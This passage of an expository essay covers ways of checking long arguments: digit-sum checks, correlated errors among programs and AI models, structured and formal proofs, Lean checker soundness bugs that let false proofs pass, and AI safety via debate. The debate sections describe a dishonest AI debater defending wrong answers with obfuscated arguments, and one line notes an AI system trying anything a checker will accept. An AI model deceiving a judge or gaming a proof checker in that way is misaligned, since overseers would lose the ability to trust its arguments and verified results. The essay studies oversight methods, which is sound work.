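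The last two results match, so the answer passes. The method works because every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The remainders of two numbers also determine the remainder of their product.

If the reader had written 92,896, its digits would have reduced to 7, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. A wrong answer that is equally likely to leave any of the nine remainders passes one time in nine, so the check catches about 89% of such errors. It also catches every change to a single digit, except a change from 0 to 9 or from 9 to 0.

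But people don't make errors at random. They often swap two digits, and casting out nines never catches this, because the order of the digits doesn't affect their sum. The wrong answer 92,969 passes just as the correct 92,996 does. The check also misses a row written in the wrong column during long multiplication. The three rows here should be 2,776, 20,820 and 69,400. If the middle one becomes 2,082, the total is 74,258, whose digits again give 8.

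Swapping neighbouring digits a and b changes a number by 9 × (a − b), or by that amount times a power of ten. So bookkeepers look for swapped digits when their two totals differ by a multiple of 9, such as the $90 above.

Casting out elevens does catch a swap of neighbouring digits. It alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting from the right, and takes the remainder after division by 11. The correct answer gives 6 − 9 + 9 − 2 + 9 = 13, which leaves 2, while 92,969 gives 19, which leaves 8. Yet 99,926, which swaps two digits two places apart, passes both checks.

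Even a crude check like this can be far more informative than a spot-check. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that a calculation of 1,000 steps contains an error that makes the answer wrong at random. If the answer passes casting out nines, the probability that it is right rises to 90%. Finding no error in 20 random steps would raise it only to about 50.5%. Casting out nines is more informative because the answer's remainder on division by nine depends on every step of the calculation.

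Checking arithmetic by comparing remainders resembles an error-spreading encoding and has the same limitation. It relies on remainders following the rules of addition and multiplication. No one knows of a similar number that could be calculated from each sentence of a legal opinion and compared with a number for its conclusion.

### Checks that fail together

Redundancy works well only if the checks tend to fail at different times. Someone who misreads 268 as 286 will multiply the wrong numbers, and casting out nines will confirm the result. Repeating the multiplication by another method won't help either, unless they go back to the original question.

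Suppose two methods each give a wrong answer 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. But suppose that in 2% of cases the reader misreads the question, which makes both methods wrong, and that all other errors are independent. Both are then wrong about 2.1% of the time, more than eight times as often as if they failed independently. Adding more methods cannot bring that figure below 2%.

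It is hard to know in advance which checks will fail together. Stegenga and Menon's *Robustness and Independent Evidence* argues that lines of evidence may depend on different materials, assumptions or theories without being statistically independent. Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* doubts that statistical independence is the right idea, and prefers an approach based on eliminating rival explanations. The bucket formula shows the appeal of this approach, because checking the cone after the cylinder was worthwhile for eliminating a wrong formula that had passed the cylinder check.

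Wimsatt describes a case in which agreement among models misled biologists. They had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help a group survive or reproduce. Almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles and found that selection between groups could overpower selection between individuals. In 1978 Wade re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model relied on at least three of them, and five models relied on all of them. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias against the idea can't be the whole explanation. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

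### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking a majority vote. Some people suggested that, with voting, hobbyists could supply the software by mail order. If three programs each fail independently once in 1,000 runs, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a million.

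Knight and Leveson tested this hope in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

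Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed.

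Some of the shared faults came from mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results after rounding. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

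About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. Revising an argument until reviewers stop objecting may also remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

Advocates of the voting method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Their original conclusion concerned only one fairly small program, and they accepted that voting could still improve reliability, though by less than it would if failures were independent.

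### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

AI systems can now write many versions of a program cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment using the original specification, 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while independent failures would have coincided about 115 times. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

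Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But more than half of the 387 comes from one program, which failed 10,469 times. Voting removed almost all of that program's failures because the other two programs outvoted it. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and a vote among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the models' instructions made little difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs,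 such as the largest a problem allowed, where checking against another program would be most useful.

Models also agree on wrong answers outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't identify which one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors always rose and fell together. For human forecasters, the usual figure is between 0.1 and 0.3.

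Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse in code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Most of the models in these studies are now out of date, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the studies give no reason to treat agreement among five models as five independent confirmations.

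### Why mathematics seldom collapses

Mathematicians have published many false theorems, but the errors have not spread throughout mathematics, even though anything follows from a contradiction by the ordinary rules of logic. Mathematicians have discussed the reasons at length on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow.

Informal arguments resist checking by random samples of their steps partly because most results have more than one support. Wimsatt compares the collapse of an assumption to a row of falling dominoes that stops at the first result with independent support. As Granville recounts, Gottlob Frege's system of axioms for mathematics turned out to be inconsistent, so every statement in it had a proof. This did little harm because nobody's confidence that 2 + 2 = 4 had ever depended on Frege's axioms.

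Granville asks whether accepted proofs are objective truths or only "culturally robust". Mathematicians could correct some flawed proofs because the underlying plan was sound enough, but others were fundamentally wrong. Acceptance also depends on what reviewers have learnt to trust. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, yet most mathematicians work as they did before. Granville compares his attitude to shopping at an organic supermarket, where he glances at the labels and investigates only if something makes him suspicious.

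Another explanation is that mathematicians have an intuitive picture of the objects they study, and a proof describes that picture. If the proof contains a mistake, they can still use the picture to find a similar proof or a slightly different theorem. Mathematicians used Roos's false theorem about limits for 41 years without much harm because, supporters say, they applied it only where it made sense to them. A machine that combined theorems blindly would have derived many false results from it.

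Critics reply that such a machine would soon have derived a contradiction, which would have exposed the error. Suppose each use of a false theorem has a 1% chance of producing a result that someone can see is wrong. After 500 independent uses, the chance that nobody has noticed is less than 1%. A false theorem can therefore last for decades if people use it only where it happens to be true, but it is unlikely to last that long if it produces many false results. If so, the long survival of a harmless false theorem is weak evidence about intuition, because a harmful one would not have survived so long.

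The objection that contradictions expose errors is strong, but it assumes that people recognise contradictions and act on them. Voevodsky went on believing his false theorem for 15 years after Simpson published a counterexample. The objection also applies only to false theorems, because a true theorem with a faulty proof never produces a contradiction, however often people use it.

Errors do sometimes spread. Bernstein lists a flaw in a 1970 argument about complex functions that later papers copied when they extended the result. The mathematicians who reported it in 2018 had to summarize the affected papers. In 2022 another group found an error in a 2010 proof in quantum information theory and warned that it put several established results in doubt. Daniel Litt described in 2025 how an attempt to prove a conjecture ran into one wrong recent paper after another. Such episodes don't undermine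 mathematics as a whole, but people working in the affected area may lose years to them.

### Confirming a conclusion and confirming an argument

Most cross-checks test the conclusion but not the argument. Someone who guessed the bucket formula, or derived it by two mistakes that cancelled out, would pass every check in the table. Similarly, anyone who tested the four-colour theorem on thousands of maps during the eleven years in which Kempe's proof was accepted would have found no counterexample, because the theorem is true. The tests would have made the theorem more credible without checking Kempe's swaps.

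Often only the conclusion matters. A shopkeeper who wants to know how much cash the shop has doesn't care whether the bookkeeper's reasoning was elegant. But the reasoning matters when people reuse an argument. Suppose an engineer argues that a bridge is safe because its steel is unusually strong, when the steel is ordinary and the bridge survives only because traffic is light. Years of safe use will seem to confirm the argument. If the town then relies on it to let heavy lorries across, or to build a second bridge for a motorway, the mistake may kill people.

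An argument's conclusion may also cover more cases than anyone can test. For example, people can test a claim about every map on only some maps. Without a sound proof, they can only hope that the untested maps resemble the tested ones.

A failed cross-check, like Simpson's counterexample, shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily where. Several overlapping checks can narrow the search. Suppose an analyst estimates the number of households in a town from its population, electricity connections and water use. If the first two estimates agree and the third is twice as high, the analyst should look first at the water figures. Wimsatt takes this idea from the philosopher Clark Glymour, who argued that tests can locate a faulty assumption only if they rely on different assumptions.

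Some claims have few or no consequences that anyone can check. A historian may argue that a war would not have happened if a certain minister had stayed in office. Letters might confirm that the minister opposed the war, and minutes might confirm that colleagues usually gave way to the minister. But nobody can rerun the year with the minister still in office, and a second historian who reaches the same view may have read the same books. A forecast for 2100 has testable consequences, but they will come too late for anyone who must act on it now. In such cases the reader has to judge the steps of the argument directly.

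## Rewriting arguments into steps that can be checked alone

A reader who has to judge an argument's steps directly can ask the author to rewrite them in a form that makes this easier. Rewriting can serve three aims. It can make a flaw easy to point to, so that a critic who finds it can show others exactly where it is. It can make every step easy to check. Or it can spread any flaw across almost the whole argument, as an error-spreading encoding does, so that reading a few random parts is enough to detect it.

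The proof that 1 = 2 shows that these aims are distinct, though people often conflate them. Its lines are numbered, so a critic can point to the error in line 5, and each line takes only seconds to check. But if the author pads the proof with enough valid lines, a small random sample will almost surely miss the error.

Splitting steps into smaller ones makes a random spot-check less likely to find a flaw, though it helps a reader who checks every step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, and the author expands each step into five. The flaw will usually end up in just one of the 5,000 new steps, so the chance that 20 random steps include it falls from 2% to 0.4%.

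### Lamport's structured proofs

In *How to Write a Proof* (1993), Lamport complained that mathematicians still wrote proofs like essays, as they had in the seventeenth century. In the structured proofs he recommends, every step has a number and its own proof, which names the assumptions and earlier steps it uses. That proof may be one short sentence or another list of numbered steps. Lamport often writes proofs more than six levels deep. Readers can read only the top level, or also read the proof of any step they doubt.

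Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, applies the method to a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook. The theorem is that a function f is increasing on an interval if its slope, f′, is positive everywhere on it. The proof uses the mean value theorem, which says that a smooth curve somewhere has the same slope as the straight line joining its ends. Lamport's version, slightly simplified, goes like this:

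- **1.** It is enough to prove f(b) > f(a) for any points a < b in the interval. *Reason: the definition of "increasing".*
- **2.** Some x between a and b has f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a).
  - **2.1.** f has a slope everywhere from a to b. *Reason: the theorem assumes it.*
  - **2.2.** f has no jumps from a to b. *Reason: 2.1, and an earlier theorem in the book.*
  - **2.3.** Step 2 follows. *Reason: 2.1, 2.2 and the mean value theorem.*
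- **3.** f′ is positive everywhere between a and b. *Reason: the theorem assumes it.*
- **4.** (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) > 0. *Reason: 2 and 3.*
- **5.** The theorem follows. *Reason: b − a is positive, so 4 gives f(b) > f(a), which is enough by 1.*

Spivak's proof began by choosing two points in the interval. Lamport couldn't justify this as a step because the book allows an interval to consist of a single point. Spivak also stopped at f(b) > f(a) without explaining why that proves the theorem. Step 1 of the rewritten proof fixes both problems. Step 2.2 supplies a condition that the mean value theorem needs, which Spivak had proved 36 pages earlier but didn't mention. A mathematician could easily fill in all of these omissions, but Lamport warns that any omission might hide an error that invalidates the proof.

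In the early 1970s, he was expanding a half-page proof from John Kelley's topology textbook for a class and discovered after five pages that it was wrong. About twenty years later, he reread the proof several times and could see nothing wrong with it. He then began rewriting it as a structured proof and found the error again within minutes. He and Martín Abadi also restructured the proofs in a paper they were writing. Almost all of the proofs contained serious mistakes, although the theorems were correct. In their next project, they repeatedly sketched a convincing proof on the blackboard, then found that the conjecture was false.

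These are the recollections of the method's inventor, and nobody measured what the same hours of ordinary rereading would have found. The Kelley story is the best evidence, because Lamport did try rereading first. The method might also have helped with Kempe's proof, because a structured version would need a step for the claim that the second colour swap is still safe after the first, and Kempe had no justification for that claim.

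Lamport concedes that the format alone doesn't eliminate errors. He thinks most of them come from stopping at too high a level. His rule is to expand a proof until the lowest steps are obvious and then go down one more level. This takes discipline, and an author who believes a false step is obvious may still stop there.

### Pseudo-formalisation

AI models can now do this kind of rewriting. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, which appeared in May 2026, describes a system in which a language model divides a proof into modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and its proof in ordinary mathematical language. Modules can use one another's conclusions, but not circularly. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions the module uses from others are correct. It then reviews the objections it raised, discards those that don't matter,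 and gives a verdict.

In one example, the solution to an olympiad problem showed that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The rewritten proof put the earlier result next to the lemma, so the checker could compare the two without rereading the whole solution.

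The researchers compared this system with the same model judging each proof as a whole. They used three collections of proofs and ran both methods up to eight times on each proof, counting an objection if it came up in any run.

| Material | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 200 AI-written solutions to contest problems | About 90% of flawed steps with either method | 28% fewer per proof with modules |
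| 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected | Roughly 60% with either method, but more with modules | Fewer with modules, though some "false" alarms may be real errors |
| 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, with 24 errors | 66% with modules and 54% without, in a single run | About a quarter of objections with either method |

Modules helped in all three tests, but many errors in research mathematics still went undetected. The last collection contains only three correct proofs, too few to reliably estimate how often the system would reject a correct one.

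The researchers also tried grading the contest solutions one step at a time without rewriting them. The model did much worse when it saw only the problem and a single step. Even with four runs, it found at most 73% of the flawed steps, and at most 73% of its objections were right. This is partly because the scoring counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error. By that standard, the last three lines of the proof that 1 = 2 are wrong, but nobody could tell from any one of them alone.

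The model did better when it could see the whole solution while grading each step, but it needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many flawed steps as a single call that judged the whole solution at once. Splitting up the work therefore doesn't explain the advantage of modules. A step in an ordinary proof usually doesn't state its premises, and a checker can't judge the step alone until somebody writes them down.

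When the researchers skipped the final review and accepted every objection to a module, the system did worse than judging the proof as a whole. Checking modules separately evidently produces many objections that only a reader of the whole proof can dismiss.

The system makes each check easier without reducing the number of checks. If the modules stay short and each depends on only a few others, a checker needs no more context for a module in a long proof than in a short one. But a proof ten times as long has about ten times as many modules, and the system has to check all of them.

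### Recording the context and sources of each step

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, published in June, makes an AI agent keep more detailed records. The agent divides a proof into minimal steps and writes out each one in full. For every step, it records three things:

- the definitions, assumptions and earlier results from the proof that apply at that point
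- any theorem from outside the proof, with a proof or a precise source and a note on why it applies
- the basic rules of logic and algebra that the step uses

The agent can mark a step as verified only when it has support for every outside theorem the step uses. It can mark a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must then reconsider that verdict. A step it can neither support nor refute stays open. The agent accepts the proof if it verifies every step, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or stops making progress. The rule about outside theorems is meant to catch mistakes like Roby's, whose proof misquoted a theorem from his own earlier paper.

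Sun tested the agent on only 21 AI-written proofs. They came from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' own research. Human experts had found 11 of the proofs sound and 10 flawed. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Method | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
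| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4 with full records | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent with full records caught all ten flawed proofs but rejected three sound ones. Overall, it was right no more often than the same model reading one sentence at a time, which caught one fewer flawed proof and accepted one more sound one. Differences that small could easily be luck. A checker that catches only 75% of flawed proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time, so the agent's perfect score on them is limited evidence of its reliability.

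Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all 21 proofs correctly when told only to look for flaws and nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects it had learnt about these proofs from public discussions, which is plausible because First Proof is well known. If so, the 21 proofs are a poor test of any recent model.

The three rejected proofs show why recording context is difficult. Two of them divide by certain entries of a matrix, which specialists assume are nonzero even though the problem as stated allows zeros. The third relies on a property that specialists assume all groups of a certain kind have, although the general definition doesn't require it. Sun calls such objections pedantic, but an outsider might find them fair because nobody had written the missing assumptions down. The agent accepted the third proof once it had the problem's conditions and a reference solution.

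### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Full formalisation takes this approach to its limit by making every step explicit enough for a computer to check.

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in about eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof follows the argument of Wiles and Taylor. It contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines of code.

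Before working on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check whether it was true. These reviews were informal and sometimes failed. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Such mistakes could waste a lot of work, but they were unlikely to corrupt the final result, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma.

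The platform that coordinated the work checked each theorem separately, assuming the other theorems it relied on. When an argument is checked in pieces, someone must also confirm that the pieces fit together, so Anthropic recompiled all the theorems and then built the whole proof as a single project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on an unproved placeholder or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Two outside checking programs also accepted the proof.

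Sampling is unnecessary here because a program checks every step. A full build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, far less than the months that people spent on Wiles's manuscript. But an error can still be confined to a single proof. If one of the 29,511 theorems had a faulty proof, someone who checked 20 of them at random would miss it more than 99.9% of the time. Encoding the formal proof as a PCP would spread errors out, but there is little need for that when a computer can check the entire proof overnight.

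Readers who want to understand the theorem gain much less from this version. It appeared without comments, and according to its documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics.

### What a reader still has to trust

Someone who relies on a formal proof needs to trust the statement, its translation and the checker, but not the steps.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it is one line long and uses only whole numbers and powers. Anthropic also confirmed that it implies the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The famous results inside the proof need more care, because the agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases they needed. The documentation warns people not to cite these versions as the general theorems. A reader who looked only at the names could easily believe that Lean had checked more than it did.

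A reader who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a faithful translation only of its final statement, since any valid proof will do. But to find out whether the author's argument works, the reader needs a faithful translation of every step. For example, Lean can verify that 16/64 = 1/4, but that doesn't make crossing out the sixes a valid way to get from one to the other.

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such translations go wrong. Their system looks for the first error in a proof by translating doubtful steps into Lean. Before the system uses Lean's result, a language model checks whether the translation means the same as the original. Two human experts reviewed 135 of these translations and judged 20 unfaithful. The model had approved 13 of the 20. Some of these had extra assumptions, some had a weaker conclusion, and some were so trivial that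 proving them meant nothing.

The filter was useful even though it let some faulty translations through. On 350 AI-written olympiad proofs, the system using GPT-5.4 with Lean gave the right answer 81% of the time, either by locating the first error or by recognising that the proof had none. GPT-5.4 without Lean was right 72% of the time. When Wang and colleagues loosened the filter to let more doubtful translations through, the system's accuracy fell to 71%, and the benefit of using Lean disappeared.

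A flaw can also vanish before anyone writes any Lean. The system first breaks a proof into smaller steps in ordinary language, and in an audit of 50 proofs, only 43 still had their first error in the right place afterwards. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, try to prevent this with a tool for mathematics students that translates each Lean step back into ordinary language and displays it beside what the student wrote, so that the student can compare the two. This relies on the student to notice a difference.

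The program that checks a proof can itself have faults. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, gives a proof of the theorem that is only a few lines long and that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a function that extracts a piece of a text. Lean's definition of the function returns an empty text if the piece starts at an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the entire original. By using both versions, one could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction.

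This fault was outside the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check on proofs. The false proof also depended on an additional axiom, which Lean shows when asked to list the axioms a proof uses, so Anthropic's build would have rejected it. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault.

The kernel itself had a more worrying fault in July. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even under the checking procedure recommended for untrusted proofs. skybrian reports in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that three days before the repair, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof had no unproved placeholders, but the kernel accepted it only because of the fault.

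A second, independently written checker called nanoda didn't share this fault but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Two checkers are very unlikely to fail on the same honest proof by accident, but they offer less protection against an author searching for a proof that fools both, or against an AI system that tries anything the checkers will accept. Developers have fixed both faults, and they can at least find and repair a fault in a checker once for everybody.

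### Arguments that nobody can translate

Formalisation has spread beyond mathematics to fields with written rules. Guo and colleagues list work on tax, law and clinical decisions. A rule that people pay 20% tax on income above $50,000 is easy to put into Lean, but a rule that exempts "reasonable" business expenses is harder because somebody has to decide which expenses are reasonable.

Arguments about policy, motives or value depend heavily on words that can be defined in more than one way, such as "fair". Suppose a city wants to charge every driver $10 a day to enter the centre, and an analyst argues that the charge is fair. A driver who earns $100 a day would pay 10% of their income, while one who earns $500 would pay 2%. The charge is fair if fairness means that everyone pays the same amount, but unfair if it means that everyone pays the same share of their income. Lean could verify a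 proof of either conclusion from its definition, but checking the steps won't settle the disagreement about which definition to use.

Motives raise a similar problem. A historian might observe that an election was near and the party was losing, and conclude that a minister resigned to protect the party. A translator could make the inference valid by adding the premise that any minister who resigns in those circumstances does so to protect the party. The computer would then approve the step, but a critic would reject the premise and name a minister who resigned in the same circumstances because of illness.

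The translation would still have been useful, because it would have shown the critic exactly what the historian was assuming. Numbered steps in plain English, with their premises written out, could do the same with much less work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* predicts that its format will also help with arguments in fields like the empirical sciences, but the researchers tested it only on mathematics. Rewriting also can't reveal a fact that the author left out, such as a doctor's advice to the minister to retire.

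## Searching for the flaw instead of sampling at random

Good reviewers look where they expect trouble, for instance at a step that draws a large conclusion in one line, rather than choosing steps at random. Suppose an argument of 1,000 steps contains one fatal flaw, and an experienced reader picks out 50 steps that look risky. If the flaw is among those 50 in four cases out of five, checking 20 of them at random finds it with probability 0.8 × 20/50, or 32%. Checking 20 steps chosen at random from the whole argument finds it only 2% of the time.

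Calif found its PHP flaw by asking a question that an older flaw had suggested. Mathematicians also look harder at statements they doubt, though some only try a few examples before reading on.

A reader's suspicions help only if flawed steps tend to look risky. Roby's misquoted isomorphism looked like a routine appeal to an established result. Kapranov and Voevodsky's claim held in all the difficult cases but failed in the simple one. A reader who went straight to the hard parts of either proof would have missed the error.

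The value of a search that finds nothing also depends on the searcher's skill. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that an argument has a fatal flaw. If a critic who finds such flaws 90% of the time reports none, the probability drops to about 9%. If the critic finds them only 2% of the time, the probability drops only to 49.5%, as it does after a clean random sample. So the reader has to know how good the critic is at finding flaws in this kind of argument.

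### Debate before a human judge

AI systems might make better critics than people because they can read and know more. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose one system, the author, offers an argument of about a million steps, far more than the human judge can read. A second system, the critic, picks the half that it claims contains a flaw. The author divides that half in two, and the critic picks again. After 20 choices a single step remains, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The human judges that step, which settles the debate. A critic that can locate the flaw will reach it every time, while one that picks halves at random will reach it about once in a million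 debates.

In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine such an exchange about a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces what the function does with that input, and the critic objects to the point where it calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. The judge now only has to settle which version is in use and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program.

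Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of a debate about a calculation with s simple operations on bits. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

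But perfect play includes finding any flaw that exists, however hard that is. Real critics have limited computing power, and experiments with human debaters soon showed how much this limit matters.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The experiments were debates about physics puzzles that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly but get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the puzzles would be hard for every judge.

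Barnes and Christiano report that even after the researchers changed the rules to deal with misleading implications and ambiguity, a dishonest debater could still often defend a wrong answer with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters knew that the argument was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the flawed step. When the argument divided into two parts, the honest debater couldn't tell which part to attack. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments existed for every puzzle they were studying.

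RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, illustrates the problem. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody has published a way to recover them from the product in a reasonable time. In this example, the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 is prime.

The honest debater says the number isn't prime and can show this without knowing its factors. If p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then a^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Since 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, 15 can't be prime, and we can calculate this without using its factors, 3 and 5. More refined tests of this kind work quickly even on numbers as large as RSA-2048. The honest debater runs one and supplies a proof that the test is reliable.

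The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. So, in a slightly adapted version of the example, the dishonest debater picks a number X below the square root and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. Exactly one is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could always tell could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range, reaching the smaller prime after about a thousand choices.

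The honest debater can therefore say only, "One of these claims must be wrong, because my argument is right." The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. If the judge checks one step of the honest argument, it will be correct, but the dishonest argument's claim about one small range of numbers will almost certainly be correct too.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could point out that checking a proof about prime numbers is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. A capable opponent should have found any mistake in the proof, so the failure to find one counts in the proof's favour. The failure to find a factor means little, because nobody would expect an opponent to find one.

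The physics debates were harder because the honest debater had no such explanation to give. Experts may sense from long practice that one approach to a puzzle is clean and another will get messy, without being able to justify this to a layperson. They may also reach an answer through concepts the judge lacks, and then have to defend it with a much longer argument than the one they used. Honest arguments therefore became long and conjunctive as well. Two of them already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters barely disagreed about any single claim at the end of a branch. The largest difference was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

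Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only when a critic choosing steps at random would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. This is true of arguments that are short or that are wrong only when they have many flaws. Random sampling already works reasonably well on these arguments.

### Writing out every step

One reply is to forbid the author to leave anything unexpanded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this approach in doubly-efficient debate, which in its simplest form has three stages:

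1. The author writes out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge.
2. The critic points to one step and says that it is wrong.
3. The human judges that step. The author wins if it is right, and the critic wins if it is wrong.

The human makes only one judgement, even if the argument has a billion steps. If people's verdicts vary, the judge needs several verdicts, but the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The honest side needs only slightly more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. These results hold when human judgement is a black box.

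An obfuscated argument doesn't work here because no step can hide a hard problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both systems can predict how a human would judge any step, so an honest critic can go through the steps until it finds a bad one. To defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime, the argument's author might have to write out a division for every possible factor, which would take far too long.

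*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this method, gives the drafting of laws as a possible use. Robert Moses held no elected office but gained enormous power in New York by putting a few key phrases in laws he drafted. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice the phrases. A critic as skilled as Moses could have pointed them out, and a judge would have had to consider only those phrases.

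Doubly-efficient debate saves the human's time but not the computer's. The critic still has to check the entire argument, and the author still has to write it. This is a serious problem if an AI system has learnt shortcuts that people don't understand. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a human, the full explanation has a million steps.

If the critic can tell which of the author's 1,000 steps is wrong, the author only has to expand that step into another 1,000, writing 2,000 steps in total instead of a million. But if neither system knows which step is wrong, the critic can't choose, and someone has to expand them all. The 2024 post considers letting the critic challenge the author to solve similar problems, some of which the critic has built around a known solution. An author who can't solve those presumably can't vouch for the original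 steps either. This works in some cases but not in others.

### A critic who gives probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, keeps the shortcuts but changes the critic's job. The critic, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
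2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
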